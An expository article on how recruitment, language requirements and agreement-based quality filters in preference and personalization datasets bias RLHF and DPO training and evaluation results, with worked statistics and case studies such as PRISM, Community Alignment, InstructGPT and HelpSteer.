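# How participant filtering in preference and personalization datasets biases alignment results

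## How people are selected for preference data, and how selection shifts an average

Preference data are records of which response from an AI system a person liked better. Developers use them to train chatbots and other language models to give answers that people approve of, and researchers use them to test how well a model can adapt to one person's tastes. No such dataset covers everyone the model will serve. Its makers recruit only some people, remove annotators whose answers look careless or unusual, and often keep only people with enough data. Participant filtering refers to all of these decisions. It can bias both training and testing, because a model trained on data from the remaining people learns what they prefer, and a test on their data measures how well the model serves them.

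People appear in these datasets as annotators or users. Annotators compare or rate responses as a task, usually for pay. Users supply data through their own activity or choices, and a model then adapts to each user. The target population is the people to whom a result should apply. The retained sample is the people and records left after all filtering.

### From one choice to a trained model

Developers usually begin with a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks one, which creates a preference pair. Some interfaces offer a finer scale, with up to eight steps between a strong preference for one response and a strong preference for the other. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that developers commonly reduce even these ratings to a binary choice before training. The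 chosen response need not be good or even correct, because the annotator indicates only which of the two is better.

The main way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes as the dominant method. It starts by fitting a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices. If responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ have scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

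$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. To fit the scores, developers adjust the reward model to make the average penalty over all preference pairs as small as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, the average penalty is smallest when the formula gives the short answer a probability of 60%, which means the short answer scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher.

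Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used this method for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to give the short and the long answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 0.41-point gap between their scores turns into odds of about 58 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction. A 60/40 split among annotators can become nearly uniform behavior in the model, so it matters a lot which answer the majority prefers.

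Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around, writing the score of a response in terms of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model. The rearranged formula also contains a term that depends only on the prompt and is very expensive to compute. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores, so that term cancels. What remains is a penalty that developers can apply directly to the language model:

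$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}})}\right), \qquad s=\beta\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{trained}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s$ is the implied score of a response, and $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to that response. The penalty shrinks as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's. DPO is simpler to run, but it doesn't protect against a skewed set of annotators, because it averages over the same preference pairs.

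### What personalization changes

RLHF and DPO, in their ordinary form, produce one model for everybody. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the shared preference behind such a model as an average of individual ones:

$$\pi_s(y\mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\left[\pi_p(y\mid u,c)\right],$$

where $c$ is the context, $y$ a response, and $u$ one user out of the set $\mathcal{U}$. An average can suit few of the people in it. In one of the survey's examples, two people ask for a view on genetic editing. One wants efficacy figures and a frank account of the uncertainty about off-target effects. The other wants to hear that the technique is like a smart eraser for mistakes in a recipe.

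A personalized model therefore takes a second input, a profile, which is a stored description or history of one user. It may hold past conversations, posts, earlier choices between responses, or facts such as profession and age. Researchers usually report the benefit as a personalization gain, the score of the personalized method minus the score of the same system without personal data. The scores may come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. A cold-start user, someone with little or no recorded history, gives the method little data to use, and Guan and colleagues list cold start among the field's technical challenges. This matters for selection because the amount of data recorded about a person may affect how much that person gains, and it often determines whether the person is in the dataset at all.

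### Where people drop out

Survey researchers have studied losses of this kind for decades, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that their lessons carry over to the labeling of training data. A survey asks questions in order to describe a population, while a labeling project collects judgments in order to predict new ones, but both need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population. The standard account, which *TED-On* (2019) sets out for research on online platforms, runs from the target population to a sampling frame (the list from which researchers can draw), then to the sample, then to those who respond. Preference datasets add several stages of their own. A typical order is this:

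| Who is left | Who has dropped out on the way |
|---|---|
| Target population | Nobody yet |
| People the project can reach | Those without the language, device or platform it uses |
| People it recruits | Those who never saw the offer, or turned it down |
| People who pass quality checks | Those who failed a test question, contradicted themselves or disagreed too often |
| People with enough data | Those with too few past records |
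| People in the test set | Those whom the researchers screened out or set aside before scoring |

The order varies between projects, and some losses, such as setting aside a random tenth of users for testing, do not skew the data. Loss at the top of the table is the hardest to repair, because recruiting more people from the same list cannot bring in anyone who was never on it. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for adjusting skewed samples, gives the example of a magazine whose election forecast failed because its list did not match the population it needed, which was voters.

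Mild differences in pass rates also compound across stages. In a hypothetical population split evenly between two groups, members of one group pass each stage 90% of the time and members of the other pass 70% of the time. After five stages, 59% of the first group and 17% of the second remain, so the sample is split roughly 78/22.

Designers must also choose who belongs in the top row. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators may have: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, supplying evidence about a fact or a community's views, or exercising a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Designers who want annotators to extend their own judgments have good reason to drop those who keep judging differently. If the annotators are there to represent the public, dropping people for disagreement distorts the public views the data should record. The same rule can therefore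 be sound quality control in one project and a source of bias in another, and many technical reports leave the annotators' role partly or wholly unstated.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much was filtered out. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Commercial vendors deliver much of this data in weekly batches, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Some developers use feedback from AI models instead of human data, and the balance between the two in the latest models is not public.

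### Filtering what a model learns, and filtering what a test measures

Filtering training data changes the model trained on it. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 annotators preferred the short answer and 40 preferred the long one. If recruitment and quality checks keep 20 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, then 60% of the retained sample prefers the long answer. The fitted gap is still 0.41 points, but in the opposite direction, and training then pushes the model toward long answers for everyone, including people who resemble the annotators who were filtered out. Such reversals also happen with real data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though they also argue that many inconsistent answers never expressed a preference.

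*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to isolate how the mix of annotators affects a trained model. The simulation started from 3,000 real tweets, each with many human judgments of whether it was offensive, and assumed a population in which half the people were more likely to see offense than the other half. The same text classifier was then trained on different mixes of simulated annotators. One mix had six from each half for every tweet, and another had nine from the less sensitive half and three from the more sensitive. With the skewed mix, the classifier's probabilities were further from the true share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the difference between the two halves increased. The F1 score, a common measure of yes/no accuracy, barely differed between the mixes. For hate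 speech, which was rare in the data, the results were unstable. A tweet classifier is very different from a chatbot, but a reward model also predicts what share of people would choose each response, so checking only whether it picks the response most people prefer could miss the same error.

Filtering test data changes a model's score without changing the model. If a researcher drops users with short histories before scoring, the average moves even though the responses are the same. This is easier to fix than a skewed training set, because the researcher can put those users back and score again, while fixing the training set requires retraining the model and perhaps collecting new data.

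Many projects filter the whole dataset with one rule before splitting it into training and test sets. The model is then trained and tested only on people who passed the filter, so a good score doesn't show how well it works for anyone else. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) recommends that errors in the training data match, as closely as possible, those in the data the model will be used on. It also warns against basing data-processing decisions on the evaluation data, since this makes performance look better than it is. A researcher makes this mistake by testing several history thresholds (the minimum number of past records a user must have) and choosing the one with the best test score.

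### How far a filter moves an average

A short piece of algebra gives the exact size of the error. Let $Y$ be any outcome that has a value for each member of the target population, such as the personalization gain, or a 1 for people who prefer the short answer and a 0 for people who don't. Let $S$ be 1 for a person the filters keep and 0 for a person they drop. Researchers want the average over everyone, $E[Y]$, and observe the average over the people kept, $E[Y\mid S=1]$. Multiplying $Y$ by $S$ wipes out the values of everyone who was dropped, so

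$$E[Y\mid S=1]=\frac{E[SY]}{P(S=1)}.$$

Because $S$ is only ever 0 or 1, $P(S=1)$ equals $E[S]$. Subtracting $E[Y]$ from both sides gives

$$E[Y\mid S=1]-E[Y]=\frac{E[SY]-E[S]\,E[Y]}{P(S=1)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)$, is positive when people with high values of $Y$ are more likely to stay, negative when they are more likely to go, and zero when staying has no linear relation to $Y$. A filter leaves the average unchanged only when this covariance is zero. Meng (2018) builds a theory of data quality on this identity in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* and stresses that it requires no assumption about how people came to be in the sample. It does require trustworthy recorded values. An annotator who clicks at random supplies a meaningless value, and the formula provides no way to detect this.

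A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 80% of a system's users have short histories and gain 1 point from personalization, while 20% have long histories and gain 6. The true average gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 points. A filter keeps every long-history user and a tenth of the others. Out of every 100 users, it keeps 20 who gain 6 and 8 who gain 1, so the reported average is 128/28, or about 4.6. This is more than double the true average, even though every individual measurement is correct. The identity gives the same answer. The covariance is 1.28 − 0.28 × 2.0 = 0.72, and dividing it by 0.28, the fraction of users kept, gives an error of about 2.6 points.

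The average can shift in the same way even if no users are removed. Suppose the researchers keep all 100 users but average over records instead of people, and each of the 20 long-history users contributes ten records while each of the 80 short-history users contributes one. The dataset then has 200 records with a gain of 6 and 80 with a gain of 1, and the average is again about 4.6.

How much a filter biases a result also depends on the question. If 70% of both groups in the example prefer polite answers, the same filter leaves that figure at 70%. Meng makes the general point that a dataset's quality is good or poor only for a particular purpose. A filter that doesn't change an average may still distort other statistics. For example, removing the users who gain most and the users who lose most, in the right proportions, leaves the mean gain unchanged but understates how widely people differ.

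A large sample gives little protection against selection bias. Meng rewrites the identity as a product of the correlation between $S$ and $Y$, the spread of $Y$, and the factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample. For the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. With about 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, this factor is about 10. The spread is about 0.5 for a near-even split, so the estimate is off by about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a truly random poll of 400 people. Preference datasets usually cover a far smaller fraction of the people their models serve, which makes the factor even larger.

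Researchers also can't estimate the correlation from the retained data alone. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) points out that both estimating it and reweighting the sample require outside information or modeling assumptions. In the invented example, the scores of the 28 retained users average 4.6 but don't show that 72 other users are missing.

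Epidemiologists face the same problem when the patients they study differ from the wider group eligible for a study. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) distinguishes internal validity, which means a result is correct for the people studied, from external validity, which means it holds for people beyond them. The average gain of 4.6 points is correct for the 28 users studied, and a company whose customers have the same mix of histories could rely on it. It would be wrong to present it as the gain that users in general can expect, because four out of five of them gain 1 point.

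## Recruitment, language and platform requirements

Most people who use chatbots are missing from preference data before anyone rates a response, because they never joined the platform where researchers recruited, live in a country it barely covers, or don't read English. These exclusions are in the top rows of the earlier table and are the hardest to correct.

Academic projects often recruit through crowdwork platforms, websites where registered workers pick paid tasks. Researchers can restrict a task by country, language or education, or require a high approval rating, the share of a worker's past submissions that earlier clients accepted. This requirement excludes some careless workers, but it also makes selection depend partly on earlier clients' judgments, and newcomers may not have enough of a record to qualify. AI companies more often buy the work from data vendors. According to Lambert,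 professional workforces now generate the data behind the most popular models, which leaves open who these people are and how their workplace shapes their judgments.

### How PRISM found its participants

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) documents its recruitment unusually well. PRISM links survey answers from 1,500 people to their ratings of responses from 21 language models. The team recruited everyone on the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023 and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because the task didn't work on phones.

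Two screening rules applied. Workers had to be fluent in English, since the project studied models and data in that language. They also had to live in the country where they were born, because the team didn't want expatriates to stand in for a country's residents. The team then ran 33 recruitment studies, nearly all of them for a single country. These are the totals and a few of the studies:

| Study | Fluent in English | Also born in the country | Took part |
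|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38,114 | 36,205 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 37,408 | 33,678 | 341 |
| South Africa | 7,061 | 6,584 | 88 |
| Portugal | 3,649 | 3,284 | 7 |
| New Zealand | 511 | 389 | 77 |
| Israel | 310 | 272 | 61 |
| Asia (one joint study) | 196 | 32 | 18 |
| All 33 studies | 111,572 | 100,585 | 1,500 |

Of the eligible workers, 69% were in the US or the UK. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa. The birthplace rule removed 10% of fluent workers overall, but only 5% in the US and 84% in the Asian study. The published counts include only people who had already passed the fluency rule, so its effect is unknown.

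Kirk and colleagues spread places across world regions and capped every country except the US and the UK at 100, so that countries with many workers on the platform would not dominate the sample. As a result, an eligible worker in Israel was about a hundred times as likely to end up in PRISM as one in Portugal. Analysts can correct for this deliberate imbalance with weights because its size is known, but weights cannot add countries where the platform had no eligible workers. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but none lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil at the time, and all those living in Asia were in Israel, Japan or South Korea.

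Regional labels can hide these gaps. Of the 50 PRISM participants listed as born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Participants often discussed the Israel–Palestine conflict, so a researcher comparing preferences on that topic by region would be drawing the "Middle Eastern" results almost entirely from people born in Israel.

The screening also let through some people who did not meet its rules. Prolific applies the rules to details stored in workers' accounts, which can be wrong or out of date. When Kirk and colleagues asked again in their own survey, 179 participants (12%) gave different countries for birth and residence, and the team kept them. About 14% rated their own English below fluent, including 42 people who chose "intermediate" and seven who chose "basic".

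### Matching a sample to the census

For the US and the UK, Prolific offered "representative" samples, which matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity and had a minimum of 300 people each. The match was only approximate. Prolific fills each category separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women. If places for one group, such as people over 65, stay empty too long, Prolific gives them to people from other groups. Cyberattacks on the project's website also made the match less exact, because some participants returned after Prolific had given their places to someone else.

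The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues drew smaller samples that were closer to the census, with 230 people for the US and 243 for the UK, but the shares of some groups still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points. They point out that a smaller sample represents people less well on characteristics they didn't match, such as income or political affiliation.

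The PRISM paper acknowledges that its participants as a whole skew white, educated and Western. About 65% are white and 59% have a university degree. Only 31 of the 1,500 are Muslim and five are Hindu. The two census samples add to the Western skew because they supply nearly half of all participants, though researchers can exclude these samples or reduce their size.

PRISM is still much broader than the early datasets Kirk and colleagues compare it with. Twenty-eight people, all in the US, contributed more than 80% of the feedback for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT had 40 labelers, and of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, fewer lived in the US than in either the Philippines or Bangladesh. Both projects collected feedback mainly in English but had very different participants, so readers can infer little about who took part from a project's language alone.

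### Hiring through a vendor

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger project from Meta. A data-labeling company hired 3,603 annotators in two waves in 2025: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the US, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. The company set pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education level. These rates are well above PRISM's and may have attracted different people, but neither project tested the effect of pay.

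Annotators had instructions to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. In Coyne's terms, they supply evidence about what people like, so any skew in who was hired biases that evidence.

Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators in the US, France, Italy and Brazil had to be native speakers of the main local language, and those in India worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. But the vendor screened all of them for some English proficiency. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's managers could audit the work. The Hindi comparisons therefore come from people who can also read English, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where nobody speaks English.

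Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators to resemble the people who use generative AI in each country, so they gave the vendor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely than others to complete the work. In India, 69% of annotators were men. No eligibility rule excluded people over 55, but they had so much trouble with the software that some needed help over live video calls. As a result, they made up only 4% of annotators in India and 12% in the US.

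The second wave targeted groups that the first had missed. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Nearly every group in it is within five percentage points of its target, and people over 55 in France and Italy are within ten. The subset isn't matched on education, which was the hardest to balance.

Annotators also differed in how much they contributed. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but a long tail completed many more, up to 249. If a reward model weights every comparison equally, the most active annotator counts almost ten times as much as the median one. But that person supplied less than half a percent of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, so the data is far less concentrated than Anthropic's 2022 data. PRISM limited the problem by asking each participant for six conversations.

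### People who select themselves

Some preference data come from volunteers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, type a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie. OpenAssistant was a public project whose volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot conversations. Both datasets therefore include only people who heard about the project and found it worth their time.

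Little is documented about who Chatbot Arena's users are. Kirk and colleagues describe them as a narrow community around Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models and demos, and say the platform's prompts lean toward coding and other practical tasks. They contrast its data with OpenAssistant's, which include demographic details from contributors who chose to give them. An optional survey adds a second round of self-selection because it describes only those who answered. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAssistant's data are mostly in English and Spanish.

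Several GPT models ranked lower with PRISM's participants than with Chatbot Arena's voters, but the two groups also asked about different things, so the gap can't be attributed to recruitment alone. Paying participants doesn't remove self-selection, because Prolific workers still choose their tasks from a list. In addition, 104 of PRISM's 1,500 participants finished the opening survey but have no conversations in the dataset.

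Commercial products collect similar data from their users. Lambert describes ChatGPT showing two answers side by side, and other chatbots offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users who ignore the buttons leave no rating, so if annoyed users click more often than satisfied ones, the ratings will make the product look worse than most users find it.

### Public input gathered by AI companies

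For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank four possible answers to each of a series of value-laden prompts. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the US. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. On average, participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias, but does not estimate its size.

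In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' views into written criteria for judging responses. One version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they say it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool. This makes recruitment even more important, because a group that is small in the sample may have no criterion in that version.

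A follow-up study gives some reassurance. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and added 297 new ones from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria slightly more than 60% of the time. The criteria therefore also predicted the preferences of people who hadn't written them, although the new group averaged fewer than ten people per country.

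Anthropic has reached many more languages by interviewing users of its chatbot, Claude. It reports that 81,000 users in 159 countries and 70 languages took part through an automated interviewer. This method excludes people who don't use Claude. Anthropic currently offers the interviewer on its Free, Pro and Max plans but not on Claude for Work or through its API, so people who use Claude only at work may never be invited. These interviews, like Anthropic's separate survey of 52,000 Americans, collect opinions about AI rather than choices between responses, so developers can't use them directly to fit a reward model.

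### What an English requirement selects besides English

In countries where English is a second language, requiring English fluency probably favors people with more schooling. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened in Community Alignment, but their figures can't isolate the effect of the requirement. About 82% of the Indian annotators had completed post-secondary education, as had 77% of the Americans, for whom English was rarely an obstacle. Crowdwork evidently attracts educated people even without a language barrier. But degrees are much less common in India than in the US, so the Indian sample differs more from its country's population in education. The English requirement may explain part of that difference, along with the vendor's hiring and the decision to target people who already use AI.

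Requiring English may also skew a sample's income and cultural outlook, but these effects are less well documented. People often learn good English through private schooling, university or an international job, and those who use it every day see more American and British media. They may then prefer the tone and assumptions of those countries. PRISM's survey had no question about income, and neither PRISM nor Community Alignment compared its participants with similar people who couldn't read English.

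Language also affects which responses annotators see. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and individual self-expression. In Hindi, some of the same models gave answers that put more weight on tradition and security. An English-only project would miss both those answers and the people who might prefer them.

Recruitment also changes the prompts when participants write their own. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. These differences were modest, and most clusters of similar prompts came from a varied mix of people.

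Recruitment sometimes skews a trait that has little to do with people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative in each of the same five countries. People within each country differed widely in the values they favored in answers to everyday prompts, but the overall pattern was similar across countries. In its American survey, Anthropic found that answers to most questions about AI didn't differ strongly by education. Neither result covers every topic or compares people who read English with people who don't.

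If the two groups differ, balancing a sample by age and gender may not help. Suppose 20% of a country's adults read English well, and 70% of them prefer blunt answers, compared with 50% of everyone else. The figure for the whole country is 54%, but an English-only sample gives 70%. If these percentages hold in every age group and for both men and women, an English-only sample balanced by age and gender still gives 70%.

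### Why projects keep the rule

Requiring fluency makes sense because people can't judge an answer they don't understand. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred a short answer to a long one. Suppose 30% of annotators can't follow the text and choose at random, while the others still split 60/40. The short answer's share drops to 57%. The reward model still favors it, but the fitted score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.28.

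The distortion is greater if those annotators judge answers by features they can see without reading. If they all pick the longer answer because it seems more thorough, the short answer's share drops to 42% and the result reverses. This is a realistic risk, since Kirk and colleagues found that even participants who had passed the fluency screen gave somewhat higher scores to longer responses.

These arguments justify requiring people to understand the language of the responses, which doesn't have to be English. For their survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues had the prompts and answers professionally translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so participants could compare them without knowing English. Translation is harder to arrange when people hold live conversations and explain their choices in their own words. Such a project needs models that work well in each language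 and auditors who can read it. Community Alignment lacked these auditors, so it required annotators who rated responses in Hindi or Portuguese to know English too.

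## Keeping annotators and labels that agree

People who get through recruitment can still be excluded, or have their ratings discarded, when a project checks the quality of its labels. One common check, an agreement filter, keeps only annotators or labels that match other annotators, the majority or the researchers. Projects may hire only people whose test answers match the researchers', or drop annotators or single ratings that are far from the rest. They may also drop whole items on which annotators split, so that neither side's view of those items reaches the model.

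Each of these filters removes mistakes, because careless annotators often disagree with careful ones. It also removes people who understood the task but preferred something else, because a single label looks the same whether the annotator was careless or had a different preference.

### Matching the researchers

OpenAI's early work shows why developers wanted such filters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelancers picked the best of four summaries. A freelancer and a researcher made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The team discarded data from low-quality workers, but the trained model still wrote summaries that the freelancers rated highly and the researchers thought were fairly poor.

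In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to get labelers to agree with them about which summaries were better. They judged summary quality "according to our judgments". New labelers practiced on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers. On one type of comparison, the labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

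For InstructGPT, OpenAI scored candidates on four things:

- how often they flagged the same text as sensitive as the researchers did
- how often they ranked responses as the researchers did
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, in the researchers' opinion
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI treated them as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively. A 75% cutoff is demanding, since researchers on the summary project, which involved different tasks, agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

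OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these people agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened labelers. This gives no sign that unscreened people were noisier, though it wasn't a controlled test of the screening. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did. This is somewhat reassuring, but InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that people with quite different tastes could agree on it.

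In a separate experiment, OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The small drop shows that the reward models had learned more than individual labelers' quirks, but it can't show how well they predict the choices of candidates whom OpenAI turned away.

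For the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reviewed its most prolific workers and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied messages to the model. It banned a few people for very poor data but did not filter on agreement, and it let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which Anthropic called poor. Anthropic did filter comparisons, keeping only those where the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. This removed comparisons that the worker rated as near-ties, whether or not other people would have found the choice easy.

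### NVIDIA's rules for HelpSteer

Newer rules are harder to find. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank) cites an analysis showing that developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The main open exception is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which Lambert describes as the largest recent release of human preference data.

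Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators in the US rate responses for helpfulness and four other qualities, each from 0 to 4. Their rules worked in this order:

1. Three people rate each response. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more people rate it.
2. Only the three ratings that agree most are kept.
3. The vendor removes ratings from people it considers "untrusted" or who consistently disagree with others.
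4. If the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response to a prompt still differ by more than 2 points, both responses are dropped.

The last rule removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

Keeping only the three closest ratings can make a dispute look like a consensus. Suppose the first three people rate a response 4, 3 and 0. The gap is 4 points, so two more people rate it. If they give 4 and 1, the closest three ratings are 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.7. If they give 0 and 1, the closest three are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.3. In both cases the kept ratings are within one point of each other, although the full set ranges from 0 to 4. Changing one rating from 4 to 0 lowers the score from 3.7 to 0.3, while the average of all five ratings would fall only from 2.4 to 1.6.

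*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar rule for direct comparisons. Three to five people rate which response they prefer and how strongly. NVIDIA keeps the three closest ratings, averages them and rounds to a whole number. If those three differ by more than 2 points, it drops the item, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. The rule treats these two very different reasons alike. NVIDIA also drops any item for which even one annotator says that neither response is valid.

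Instructions can reduce disagreement among annotators before any filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that NVIDIA told annotators to focus on the substance of a response. A language model sorted the reasons they gave, and only 5.9% mentioned style, although earlier studies had found that style strongly influences people's choices. The guidance changed either how annotators judged responses or which reasons they thought acceptable to write down.

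These rules partly account for the high agreement in the finished dataset. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings for each item and removed annotators who often disagreed. It then rose to 0.791, without any new ratings, when the researchers dropped the items with the widest gaps between ratings. Kappa for complexity and verbosity, which were not used to decide what to drop, rose by only about 0.01 in that step.

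### How a filter creates a majority

An invented example shows what this can do to a measured preference. On a set of contested items, 70% of annotators choose response A nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose response B nine times in ten. Measured support for A is

$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1=0.66.$$

The project then drops everyone who usually opposes the majority, which leaves only the first group. Support for A rises to 90%, although nobody changed their mind. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead over B grows from 0.66 points to 2.20. Two randomly chosen annotators now agree 82% of the time instead of 55%, so the dataset also looks cleaner.

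Whether a real cutoff removes the smaller group depends on how many of the items are contested. Suppose everybody gives the majority answer to 95% of uncontested items, and the project requires 75% agreement with the majority. If one item in five is contested, people in the smaller group match the majority 78% of the time and stay. If two in five are contested, they match it 61% of the time and are all removed. People in the larger group match it 94% and 93% of the time, so they stay in both cases. Two projects with the same annotators and the same cutoff can therefore end up with very different samples, and the project with more contested items loses more of the people who disagree with the majority on them.

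Datasets can also filter labels by agreement with the research staff instead of with the majority of annotators. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a safety dataset in which 70 full-time crowdworkers labeled answers as harmful or harmless. Early on, the workers and researchers disagreed about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization, which the researchers attributed to overly simple criteria. A quality-control team then checked the work against the researchers' standards and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some of that rise probably came from clearer definitions, but workers may also have learned which answers the checkers would accept, and the two effects can't be separated using the agreement rate alone.

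### Why accuracy rises on test items with high agreement

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the response a person chose. Disagreement between people limits how high this figure can be. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who that person is. If 90% prefer A, the limit rises to 90%.

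Suppose annotators split 90/10 on half the items in a test set and 60/40 on the other half. A model that always predicts the majority label scores 75%, the best possible accuracy. If the researchers remove the contested half, the same model scores 90% without having improved.

Using a majority vote as the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. With three annotators per item, the vote goes against the population's preference 35% of the time when the population splits 60/40 on an item, and 3% of the time when it splits 90/10. A model that always predicted the population's majority preference would therefore score 65% on the 60/40 items and 97% on the 90/10 items.

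Stiennon and colleagues used this kind of filtered test set to choose between reward models. Labelers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, the researchers found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, and kept only the labels above it in the validation set. This makes comparisons between models less noisy, which helps when the differences are small, but it also means that OpenAI chose its reward models by their performance on the clearer cases. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest, so the choice of items matters a great deal.

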